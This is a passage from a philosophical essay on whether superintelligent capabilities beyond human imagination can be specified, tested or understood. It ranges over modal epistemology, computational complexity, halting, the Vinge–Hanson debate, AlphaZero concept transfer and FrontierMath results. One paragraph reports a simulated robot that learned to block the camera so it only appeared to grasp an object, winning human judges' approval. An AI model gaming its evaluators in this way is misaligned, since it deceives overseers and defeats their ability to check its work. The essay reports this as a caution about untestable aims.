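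There are also several kinds of possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) counts something as logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, and as physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. Many philosophers put metaphysical possibility between the two, covering all the ways the world could have been, including ways with different laws of nature. Hume's maxim is at best a guide to metaphysical possibility, since people can conceive of physically impossible things, such as a spacecraft travelling at ten times the speed of light. A clear description of a superintelligence therefore does little to show that one could be built. The converse of the maxim would be much more useful to a critic. Whatever is metaphysically impossible is also physically impossible, so a proof that superintelligence is metaphysically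 impossible would show that it cannot be built.

### Picturing and conceiving

In the sixth of his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes compared a triangle with a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides. He could picture the triangle's three sides clearly. He understood just as well that a chiliagon has a thousand sides, but his image of it was confused, and was the same as his image of a figure with ten thousand. Descartes concluded that picturing something is different from understanding it.

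If the corners of a regular chiliagon, a thousand-sided polygon, are a metre from its centre, its sides are never more than about five thousandths of a millimetre from the circle through those corners. No mental image could show the difference between the chiliagon and the circle. But we can calculate with a little geometry that the chiliagon has 498,500 diagonals and that each of its angles is 179.64 degrees, compared with 179.964 degrees for a regular ten-thousand-sided polygon.

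Premise 3 of the objection is that if people can't imagine a capability, nobody can say what it is. If "imagine" means "picture", the chiliagon is a counterexample to the principle behind the premise, because we can't picture a polygon with 1,000 sides but can say exactly what it is. The objection is more plausible if "imagine" means "conceive", that is, to form a consistent and sufficiently detailed idea of something.

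### Finding a thing inconceivable and failing to conceive it

In an influential 1993 account, the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that conceiving that something is so means imagining a world that one takes to make it true. The imagined world doesn't have to be complete in every detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yablo thinks conceiving provides evidence of possibility much as seeing provides evidence about our surroundings, though both can mislead us.

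Yablo called a claim inconceivable only when every world a person can imagine is one they take to make the claim false. The claim that there is a square circle is an example, because whenever we imagine a figure clearly enough to see that it is square, we can also see that it isn't a circle.

Some claims seem to a person neither conceivable nor inconceivable. Yablo's example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, which nobody had proved or refuted when he wrote. We can imagine a computer reporting an enormous even number as a counterexample, or mathematicians celebrating a proof, but the computer could be faulty and the proof could contain a mistake. Neither scene settles whether the conjecture is true, and we can't infer which answer is possible from our failure to imagine one that does.

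The claim that some machine has an ability people can't grasp is like Goldbach's conjecture in that imagination doesn't settle whether it is true. We can imagine a machine that keeps getting results by steps nobody can follow. This may not be enough to make the claim true, since the steps might be simple ones that people have overlooked, but nothing in what we imagine makes it false. The critic has failed to conceive of the ability, which is different from finding it inconceivable in Yablo's sense.

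David Chalmers, another philosopher, drew two further distinctions. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, he calls a statement negatively conceivable if reasoning alone can't rule it out, and positively conceivable if someone can coherently imagine a situation in which it is true. Each kind of conceivability can be prima facie, which means that the statement passes the test after some thought, or ideal, which means that it would still pass however good the reasoning became. "There is a flying pig" is prima facie conceivable and, Chalmers thinks, almost certainly ideally conceivable too. The two distinctions give four ways for a statement to fail:

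| | After some thought (prima facie) | However good the reasoning (ideal) |
|---|---|---|
| Not positively conceivable | This person can't coherently imagine a situation in which it is true | No possible thinker could coherently imagine one |
| Not negatively conceivable | This person thinks that reasoning alone rules it out | Reasoning alone does rule it out |

A critic who can't imagine what a superintelligence would do hasn't yet shown that it is impossible. To show that, the critic has to find a contradiction in the idea. Even showing that no thinker could positively conceive of a superintelligence might not be enough. Chalmers allows that the world may have features that no thinker could positively conceive, and he knows of no easy way to rule them out.

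Chalmers gives the example of a creature whose colour experience varies along twelve dimensions, while ours varies along three: hue, saturation and brightness. We can't imagine what the creature sees, but no reasoning rules it out, and Chalmers attributes our failure to our lack of the relevant concepts. A creature that had those concepts could presumably conceive of the situation easily.

The right-hand column is also a problem for critics who call the idea of a superior intelligence meaningless. Chalmers considered defining ideal conceivability by what a reasoner without human limitations would find. He worried that such a reasoner might not be possible, since for every possible reasoner there might be a better one. He therefore relied on the idea of better reasoning instead. A critic can use this idea without believing that any superhuman reasoner will ever exist, but not while holding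 that "better reasoning than ours" has no meaning. A critic who holds that view can't appeal to ideal inconceivability, the only kind that would support the stronger objection.

### Things that people once found inconceivable

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill argued that what people can conceive depends largely on what they are used to. He noted that for centuries many educated people refused to believe that anyone lived on the opposite side of the Earth, because they could not conceive of people standing there upside down without falling off. Later, followers of Descartes rejected Newton's theory of gravity because they could not conceive of the Sun pulling on the Earth across empty space.

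Mill was arguing against William Whewell, a historian and philosopher of science who thought that some scientific laws are necessary because, once we understand them, we can't conceive of their being false. One of Whewell's examples was the law that chemical elements combine only in fixed proportions. Chemists were still arguing about this law in the first decade of the nineteenth century, during Whewell's lifetime, and Mill concluded that familiarity had made it seem necessary to Whewell. Later chemistry supports Mill, because some solids break the law, such as wüstite, an iron oxide in which the ratio of iron to oxygen varies.

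These examples refute the claim that whatever people find inconceivable is impossible. They also involve a stronger kind of inconceivability than the objection from unimaginable capabilities does, because Mill's subjects considered a definite proposal and felt sure it could not be true, rather than merely failing to think of something.

But Mill chose cases in which the feeling had misled people, so they don't show how often it does. His example of gravity is also weaker than he could have known, because in Einstein's theory the Sun doesn't act instantaneously on the Earth across empty space. The Cartesians therefore had some reason to be uncomfortable with Newton's account, though they were wrong to reject his law of gravity.

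### Transparent iron

Believers in superintelligence can also overestimate their imaginations. In a 1998 paper, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that people know a great deal about everyday possibilities, such as whether they could rearrange the furniture, but very little about possibilities remote from ordinary life. According to *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021), he thinks we can't even have reasonable beliefs about whether disembodied souls or a perfect being could exist.

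Van Inwagen compared judging what is possible with judging distances by eye. People are good at judging the distance to a nearby tree, but for most of history they were confidently wrong about the Sun and stars. Visser (2019) notes that the comparison allows for progress, because astronomers found the real distances once they began to reason about them. But van Inwagen thought many questions about possibility would remain out of reach.

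One of van Inwagen's examples is transparent iron. He wrote that philosophers who think they can conceive of it "are fooling themselves". We might imagine a scientist holding up something that looks like a lump of glass and accepting a Nobel Prize for making transparent iron, but he argued that nothing in this scene settles whether the lump is iron. To imagine transparent iron, we would have to imagine the material's structure in about as much detail as a physicist trying to explain its properties.

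Many descriptions of superintelligence resemble the prize ceremony. Someone who imagines a machine announcing a cure for ageing has imagined the announcement, and possibly some healthy people aged 200, but not what makes it a cure. By van Inwagen's standard, this gives no reason to think such a machine is possible, but it gives no reason to think it impossible either. Aaronson's fast Einstein is a somewhat better case because it starts from a mind that existed and changes only its speed, although nobody can describe in detail how to simulate that mind.

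Van Inwagen's standard may be too strict. *Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* defends a version of Yablo's account against him and argues that his argument also threatens everyday knowledge of what is possible. Hardly anyone who says that a table could stand on the other side of the room can describe the table's atoms, or the forces that would hold it together as it moved. A natural reply is that people have moved many tables, so they don't need to work out the physics each time. But this reply makes knowledge of possibility depend on experience of similar cases, so it gives more support to claims about machines that resemble existing minds or machines than to claims about abilities unlike any that people have met.

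### Speaking of what nobody can conceive

Another argument is that talk of inconceivable abilities is self-defeating. To say that a superintelligence might have an ability nobody can conceive of, we have to think about that ability, so it seems we have conceived of it.

George Berkeley used an argument of this form in 1710, and again in his *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), to show that nothing exists outside all minds. Hylas, who believes in matter, says that he can easily conceive of a tree that nobody perceives or thinks of. Philonous, who speaks for Berkeley, replies that Hylas is thinking of the tree as he speaks. A tree that someone conceives of can't also be one that nobody conceives of, so Hylas has contradicted himself, and he gives in.

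He should not have done. There are two things that he might be claiming:

1. He conceives that there is some tree of which nobody conceives.
2. There is some tree of which he conceives, and he conceives of it as one of which nobody conceives.

Philonous shows that it is confused to think of a particular tree as one that nobody thinks about. But Hylas only needs to claim that there are such trees, and he can do that without having a particular one in mind. A detective who finds a body with a knife in its back can believe that somebody is guilty before she suspects anyone. Similarly, there are almost certainly trees in Siberia that nobody has ever thought about, and we can say so without thinking about any one of them.

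The same distinction applies to abilities. We can understand the general claim "Some possible mind has an ability that no human being can conceive" without conceiving of the ability, so the claim avoids Berkeley's contradiction. Whether any such abilities exist is a separate question. The claim also has very little content, since it doesn't identify any ability or include a way to tell whether a machine has it. It gives nobody a reason to believe that such a machine is possible.

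Mathematics has a more exact example. Suppose we have a precise language for describing numbers, such as the language of elementary arithmetic. Every description in it is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so we can list the descriptions by length, and alphabetically within each length. We then cross out any that don't describe exactly one real number between 0 and 1. Next we form a new decimal between 0 and 1. Its first digit is 6 if the first digit of the first number on the list is 5, and otherwise it is 5. We choose its second digit in the same way from the second digit of the second number, and so on. The new number differs from every number on the list in at least one digit, so the language can't describe it. The list also leaves out far more numbers than it contains. We therefore know that there are real numbers the language can't describe, without having any particular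 one in mind.

The last paragraph seems to describe one of the missing numbers in a few English sentences. This isn't a contradiction, because those sentences apply the phrase "picks out" to the chosen language as a whole, and the language can't express that idea about itself. A richer language can describe the number, but it leaves out others. Each fixed language of this kind therefore leaves some numbers out, but we can't conclude that some real numbers have no finite description in any language. Joel David Hamkins, David Linetsky and Jonas Reitz showed in 2013 that if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they have models in which every real number has a finite definition.

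### How much a failure of imagination counts for

Failing to conceive of something can be evidence that it is impossible. The evidence is stronger the more likely we would be to conceive of it if it were possible.

Suppose someone thinks a thing has a 50 per cent chance of being possible, and that she would certainly fail to conceive of it if it were impossible. She tries to conceive of it and fails. If she had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding were the thing possible, her confidence that it is possible should fall to about 9 per cent. If she had only a 5 per cent chance, her confidence should fall to about 49 per cent.

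An architect who can't think of any way to fit a staircase into a small house has some reason to think it can't be done, because she knows the materials and has designed many staircases. Failing to conceive of an ability that, by hypothesis, exceeds human imagination gives us little reason to think it impossible, because we would expect to fail whether or not it is possible. To show that a capability is impossible, a critic would have to take a description of it and show that it conflicts with logic or a law of nature, as physicists did with perpetual motion.

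## How to specify a capability without knowing how it works

According to premise 3 of the objection, nobody could give such a description of a capability that people can't imagine. Yet people often say exactly what they want before anyone knows how to achieve it. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree on a voyage from Britain to the West Indies. Some astronomers hoped to do it by measuring the Moon's position among the stars. A clock that kept the time of its home port would also work, but on a six-week voyage it could gain or lose only about three seconds a day, because the Earth turns half a degree in two minutes. No clock in 1714 was that accurate at sea. John Harrison, a carpenter turned clockmaker, sent a watch to Barbados in 1764, and after 47 days it was wrong by about 39 seconds.

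Parliament had given an outcome specification, a description of what a capability achieves and how people will check that it has succeeded. It had not given a method specification, a description of the steps by which the capability achieves its result. When Harrison succeeded, Parliament wanted the method as well. Under a new Act of 1765, he had to explain the watch to get the first half of the money and show that other makers could copy it to get the rest. This was reasonable, because the navy needed many watches. But even without a method, Parliament had known for fifty years what it was asking for.

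We can write an outcome specification as a relation R(x, y), which holds when y is an acceptable answer to the question x. A machine has the capability if, for every question x on an agreed list, it produces within an agreed time a y for which R(x, y) holds. This definition doesn't depend on how the machine gets from x to y.

Premise 3 is true if describing a capability requires a method specification, because by hypothesis nobody can give one, and false if an outcome specification is enough. A critic who insists on the method must hold that nobody in 1714 could say what finding the longitude at sea meant, and that nobody can say what a cure for a disease is until someone has found one.

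### Finding an answer and checking one

To find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to give 8,633, someone can divide it by the prime numbers in order. The first 23 leave a remainder, and the 24th, 89, divides it exactly to give 97. Someone who already has the answer needs only one multiplication to confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633.

As a number gets larger, finding its prime factors quickly becomes much harder than checking them. Suppose a number with 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits, is the product of two primes with 1,024 binary digits each. Checking the primes by multiplying them by hand would take about 95,000 single-digit multiplications, which is several weeks of work, and a computer can do it in far less than a thousandth of a second. Finding the primes by trying each one in order is hopeless, because there are more than 10^305 to try. Mathematicians know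 much better methods, but even those appear too slow on ordinary computers. In 2001 RSA Security offered $200,000 for the factors of one such number, and nobody had claimed the prize when the contest ended in 2007.

An earlier contest began in 1977, when Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, the inventors of a widely used code, published a 129-digit number and offered $100 for decoding a message that its factors would unlock. Rivest estimated that factoring the number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers did it in 1994 after about eight months, using the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance had devised in 1981. The three inventors had specified the result exactly, though they couldn't have described the quadratic sieve in 1977.

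Computer scientists study the gap with two classes of yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the questions for which every correct "yes" has a reasonably short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Questions like "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" are in NP, because the factor 89 is evidence that the answer is yes.

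Every question in P is also in NP, since a computer that can work out the answer doesn't need evidence. A computer can also answer any question in NP by trying every possible piece of evidence, although this may take exponentially long. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that some questions in NP are as hard as any in the class, so a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every question in NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, but most computer scientists believe they are, mainly because decades of work have not produced a fast method for any of the hardest questions. In a 2019 poll by William Gasarch, 88 per cent of respondents held this view.

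Factoring could turn out to be easy even if P and NP are different, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. Neither point affects what "factor this number" means, because we know what the answer would look like without knowing how hard it is to find.

A weaker judge can test some abilities by asking questions, even when they leave no evidence that the judge can read. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a woman claims that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks her whether he swapped them. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and the chance that she guesses right twenty times in a row is one in 1,048,576. If she answers correctly all twenty times, he can be almost certain that she has an ability he lacks,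 although he never sees the difference himself.

Computer scientists call such a procedure an interactive proof. Shamir proved in 1990 that a judge with modest computing power can check a far more powerful machine's answers to any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The judge tosses coins and questions the machine, and has only a tiny chance of accepting a wrong answer, even if the machine is designed to deceive him. Most researchers think the class of problems that can be checked this way is much larger than NP.

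### A capability that no program can have

A halting oracle is a device that takes any computer program and its input, and correctly reports whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. It would be very useful. For instance, someone could use it to settle Goldbach's conjecture by writing a short program that tests the even numbers from four upwards and stops at the first counterexample. The conjecture is true exactly when the oracle reports that this program will run for ever.

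In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. D reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it read its own text. D then runs for ever if H reports that the program would stop, and stops if H reports that it would run for ever. When D reads its own text, it does the opposite of what H reports it will do, so H is wrong whichever answer it gives, and no such program can exist.

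Turing's proof is about programs, but in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Matthew Fox argues that almost certainly no physical device can compute something that a program can't, however intelligent its designer. As far as anyone knows, everything in the universe obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer. Fox calls his claim a thesis about physics and not a theorem, so new physics could overturn it.

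The halting oracle is consistent because every program either stops or doesn't, so a correct set of answers exists. It is only partly recognisable. If the oracle's answer is that a program will stop, we can confirm it by running the program and waiting. But for any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, some programs run for ever and can't be proved to do so from those axioms. And if Fox is right about physics, the oracle isn't realisable. A capability can therefore have an exact outcome specification and still be impossible. Someone who says precisely what a superintelligence would do has answered premise 3, but still has to give a reason to think that a machine could do it.

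### Predicting a result without predicting the moves

In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than some other grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell them apart by their moves. If he had to predict what either player would do, he would choose the move that looked best to him, so his prediction would be the same for both. But he expects Kasparov to win a game between them, and a draw or a loss would count against his belief.

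Chess ratings put numbers on such expectations. Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above the opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points a game, with a draw counting as half a point. Kasparov's highest rating was 2,851, which is 351 points above the 2,500 a player must reach to become a grandmaster. At that rating, he should average 0.88 points a game against an opponent rated 2,500. Because ratings depend only on results, someone who doesn't understand any of the moves can calculate this figure.

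In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the roads and can plan well enough to get there.

The online encyclopedia Arbital's entry *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict all of a stronger player's moves. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, as a program becomes more capable, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

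But unpredictable moves alone are not a sign of skill. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* gives the example of an opponent who chooses at random among moves that look reasonable. A beginner can't predict that opponent's moves either, but has no reason to expect to lose.

A reader in the discussion thread *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins also give predictable results by unpredictable steps. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but in 10,000 tosses the number of heads will almost certainly be between 4,800 and 5,200. This is a good objection to treating the pattern as a mark of intelligence. However, we can predict the number of heads just from the chances on each toss, while predicting the result of Kasparov's game requires knowing what he is trying to do. If he wanted to lose as quickly as possible, the same skill would lead us to expect a loss instead of a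 win.

Our confidence in Kasparov comes from the many games he has won. Nobody has a record like that for a superintelligence, so we can say only that if a machine is far better than people at a task, and is trying to do it, it will probably succeed where they would fail. This gives the claim of superiority a testable meaning, but it is not evidence that anyone could build such a machine.

A track record is also a poor guide to unfamiliar conditions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a contrived position that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluates as a win, though a person can easily see that it's a draw. A machine's limits can make it more predictable, too. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out, a novice can't imagine every move a chess program might make, but knows that it won't knock the board over.

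Outside games, skill may make little difference to the result. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* gave the example of predicting the weather a year ahead, where a much more intelligent forecaster might do no better than anyone else. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about twenty days.

### Vinge, Hanson and the word "unknowable"

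Some advocates of superintelligence have denied that people can predict even its results. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge called what lay beyond the opaque wall "unknowable". If he meant this literally, he conceded premise 3.

The economist Robin Hanson edited *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* in 1998, inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's ideas. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on an email list. Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" that stopped intelligent people from thinking seriously about what might come after superhuman machines. He also argued that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly.

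Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He made a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. He imagined a superhuman mind whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but drew on vast unconscious work. Such a mind would be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

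In the same replies, Vinge recalled suggesting that, after the arrival of superhuman intelligence, people could attain any goal that a human could state and whose success they could measure objectively. This claim about outcome specifications is far too strong. A halting oracle that worked on every program would be a counterexample, at least if Fox is right about physics. Vinge accepted that another commentator, Michael Nielsen, had given good examples of clear goals that nobody could attain, and he did not expect superhumans to compute effectively with infinite numbers.

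In *Singularity*, a message to the email list, Hanson (1998) was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", and found it hard to object to the new wording. He thought the main disagreement was now about timing. Most people would accept that their descendants a billion years from now might be very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Nine days later, Hanson was more disappointed, and complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

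Hanson was right that the milder claim is much less striking. It is also easier to defend, but it doesn't support premise 3, because a new technology can be harder to understand than any before it and still have results that people can name and check. Most drivers don't know how satellite navigation works, but they can tell whether it has brought them to the right street.

### Aims without a reliable test

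Outcome specification works well for factoring because everyone agrees on the test and nobody can cheat it. Many things that people might want from a superintelligence lack such a test. *Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a historical dispute that its author can't conceive of a superintelligence resolving, because the dispute is over legitimacy and obligation and has no solution to find. The essay also discusses the Vietnam War, in which Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, brought in brilliant young analysts. They reasoned carefully, but the outcome was still a catastrophe, partly because they had no reliable way to measure progress.

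The demand that machines minimise harm raises the same difficulty. Fox takes up the philosopher Derek Leben's question of whether insulting people, lying to them or trespassing on their property counts as harm. Leben also asked how likely a harm has to be before a machine must avoid it. Until people answer such questions, they haven't specified the outcome.

People can often replace a vague aim with a narrower one. There is no agreed test for "a just peace", but we can check whether two governments sign a treaty and keep it for fifty years. A machine could pass that test by drafting fair terms or by helping one side terrify the other. The narrower aim is easier to test because it leaves out justice, which was the point of the original aim.

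A machine can also win a judge's approval without doing what the judge wanted. In 2017 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray of OpenAI described a simulated robot that learned from people who watched short videos of its attempts and chose the better one. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

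Judges also make mistakes when nobody is exploiting their weaknesses. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found an error. Factoring is safer because multiplying the proposed factors exposes a wrong answer, however persuasive the machine is. For tasks without such a test, the more persuasive a machine is, the less reason people have to trust their own approval of its answers.

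An outcome specification also has to use concepts that people have. Someone in 1700 could have asked for a cure for smallpox without knowing anything about vaccines, but could not have asked for a neutrino detector, because nobody had the concept of a neutrino. That person could have learned the concept with enough physics lessons. But if a capability served ends that no human could ever grasp, people could specify only those of its effects that they had concepts for. The colour-blind man could design a test of the woman's ability only because he knew what it was for two balls to be different.

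Premise 3 is therefore true of a capability that serves an end nobody can conceive and has no effects that people could describe. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require such a capability, because it refers to "domains of interest", and people can name the domains that interest them.

### Whether there could be a general test for superintelligence

Even a precise definition may not give us a procedure for deciding which machines satisfy it. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue that no procedure can decide, for every machine, whether it is intelligent or whether it will harm people. Fox disputes their argument.

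He calls any set of programs a trait. A trait is semantic if it depends only on which output a program gives for each input, so two programs that give the same output for every input either both have it or both lack it. For example, never giving the answer 7 is a semantic trait. A trait is syntactic if it also depends on how the program works, such as how many internal states it has or how long it takes.

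Henry Rice published a theorem in 1953 showing that no program can examine an arbitrary program and always correctly report whether it has a given semantic trait, unless every program has the trait or none does. Alfonseca and colleagues treated intelligence as a semantic trait. Fox thinks it also depends on speed, since a version of ChatGPT that took a year over every reply would seem less intelligent. He is more confident that superintelligence depends on speed, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity must surpass them at bullet chess, in which each player has a minute or two for the whole game.

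Adding useless loops to a program makes it slower without changing its answers. Fox uses this to prove that a trait with a time limit can't be semantic, provided that at least one program has it. So if superintelligence has a time limit, Rice's theorem doesn't show that it is undecidable. But Fox only conjectures that it has one, and he doesn't prove that superintelligence is decidable. Syntactic traits can also be undecidable. For example, no program can pick out exactly those programs that have an even number of states and stop on every input. If a program has an odd number of states, we can add an unused one without changing what it does, so we could use a test for this trait to find out which programs always stop, which no program can do.

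A time limit may help less than Fox hopes. Suppose that S is a superintelligent program, and that superintelligence requires good answers to questions of every length. For any program P, we can modify S so that when it receives a question *n* letters long, it first runs P for *n* steps. If P has stopped by then, the modified program answers with nonsense, and otherwise it answers as S would. Running P adds little time, so the modified program stays within any reasonably generous limit. It answers every question well if P never stops, but answers every sufficiently long question with nonsense if P stops. A general test for superintelligence would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

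This would not make "superintelligent" meaningless, just as Turing's proof does not make "stops" meaningless. People can also still prove things about particular programs. No procedure can decide for every program whether it stops, but in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished determining which of nearly 17 trillion simple machines stop when started from a blank tape. These were all the machines with five states and two symbols. Fox agrees with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that people don't have to judge an arbitrary machine from outer space, because they choose what goes into the machines they build. But he worries that they are losing this advantage as AI systems become harder to interpret.

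The argument from the modified S also depends on questions having no maximum length. If the definition of superintelligence covers only a fixed list of questions, with a time limit and an agreed way of marking the answers, examiners can test any program by running it on every question and marking the results. This would rarely be practical. There are more than 10^1431 possible questions of 1,000 characters using 26 letters and a space, so examiners would have to choose a sample.

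## What machines that outperform people show about understanding them

Chess and Go players can be compared by having them play each other, without choosing a sample of questions. Machines have beaten the best people at both games, and in 2026 AI companies began to claim proofs of theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades. In each case, people could say beforehand what would count as success. It is harder to establish how well they understood afterwards what the machines had done, though one study of chess players has tried to measure this.

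### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players thought a stone usually gave the opponent too much territory along the edge. The move surprised the commentators and Lee, who thought for more than ten minutes before replying. AlphaGo estimated that a strong human player would choose the move about once in 10,000 times.

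Professionals have since explained move 37 by the stone's influence over the centre of the board. It is hard to tell how good this explanation is, because someone who knows that a move worked can usually find a reason for it, and that reason may not be what made the move strong. A player who understood the move should be able to find similar moves in unfamiliar positions.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

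In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried a test of this kind in chess. They used AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be detected in the activity of the program's artificial neurons. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have.

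Inside AlphaZero, each position becomes a list of numbers, which are the activities of the neurons in one layer of its network. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a second list, *v*, which gives each neuron a weight. Multiplying each activity by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the position shows the concept. To find the weights, they used the lines of play that AlphaZero examines before it moves. They compared its preferred line with inferior ones and looked for weights that satisfy

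v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t,

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activities at step t of the preferred line and of an inferior line. The preferred line therefore always shows at least as much of the concept. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way. The method also favours lists in which most weights are zero, to keep each concept simple. Nobody has to name the concept or label any examples.

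To focus on advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one should average about 0.61 points a game against the weaker.

Many of the resulting candidates were already known to people or applied to only a single position. To remove those that were not teachable, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a pupil. They chose a version that initially agreed with the full-strength one on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's positions. They then trained it on some of the concept's positions and tested it on the others. Pupils improved much more after training on a concept's own positions than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

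The researchers then tested whether the remaining concepts were new. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activity in each set. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's patterns than from the same number of human patterns, whatever that number was. This removed 27.1 per cent of what was left, so fewer than two candidates in a hundred survived both tests. The novelty test is objective, but it covers only what grandmasters have played, so an idea that players knew but rarely used could pass as new.

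Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took the pupil's place. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
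| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of how much this average might vary by chance) of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 extra puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

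The study also had no control group of grandmasters who attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The later puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. Seeing the solutions may also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think champions are less likely to be affected because they look for surprising moves anyway. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

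One puzzle illustrates what the players learned. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to that square. The pawn's advance exposed the black king, so a few moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without the advance, the same sacrifice would lose. A strong player can follow this reasoning once someone points it out.

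The concept behind the puzzle is harder to grasp. In another puzzle that illustrates it, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the two plans have in common. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. He may have learned to use an idea that nobody has put into words, much as people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. With so few puzzles, however, his improvement could easily be luck.

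The results don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers kept only ideas that a weaker program could learn quickly. The discarded ideas may include some that are too hard for people, along with many that were worthless.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems with definite answers that a computer can mark. The hardest problems are in Tier 4. The research organisation's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13 per cent. A later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, reached 38 per cent, according to Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98 per cent for the model of that name. Epoch had corrected the collection in June and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems, so the last score isn't strictly comparable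 with the others.

The speed of this progress surprised forecasters. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's play-money prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the chance of a score of 90 per cent or more by the end of the year at about 4 per cent. They could bet on such a score because they already knew what it would mean.

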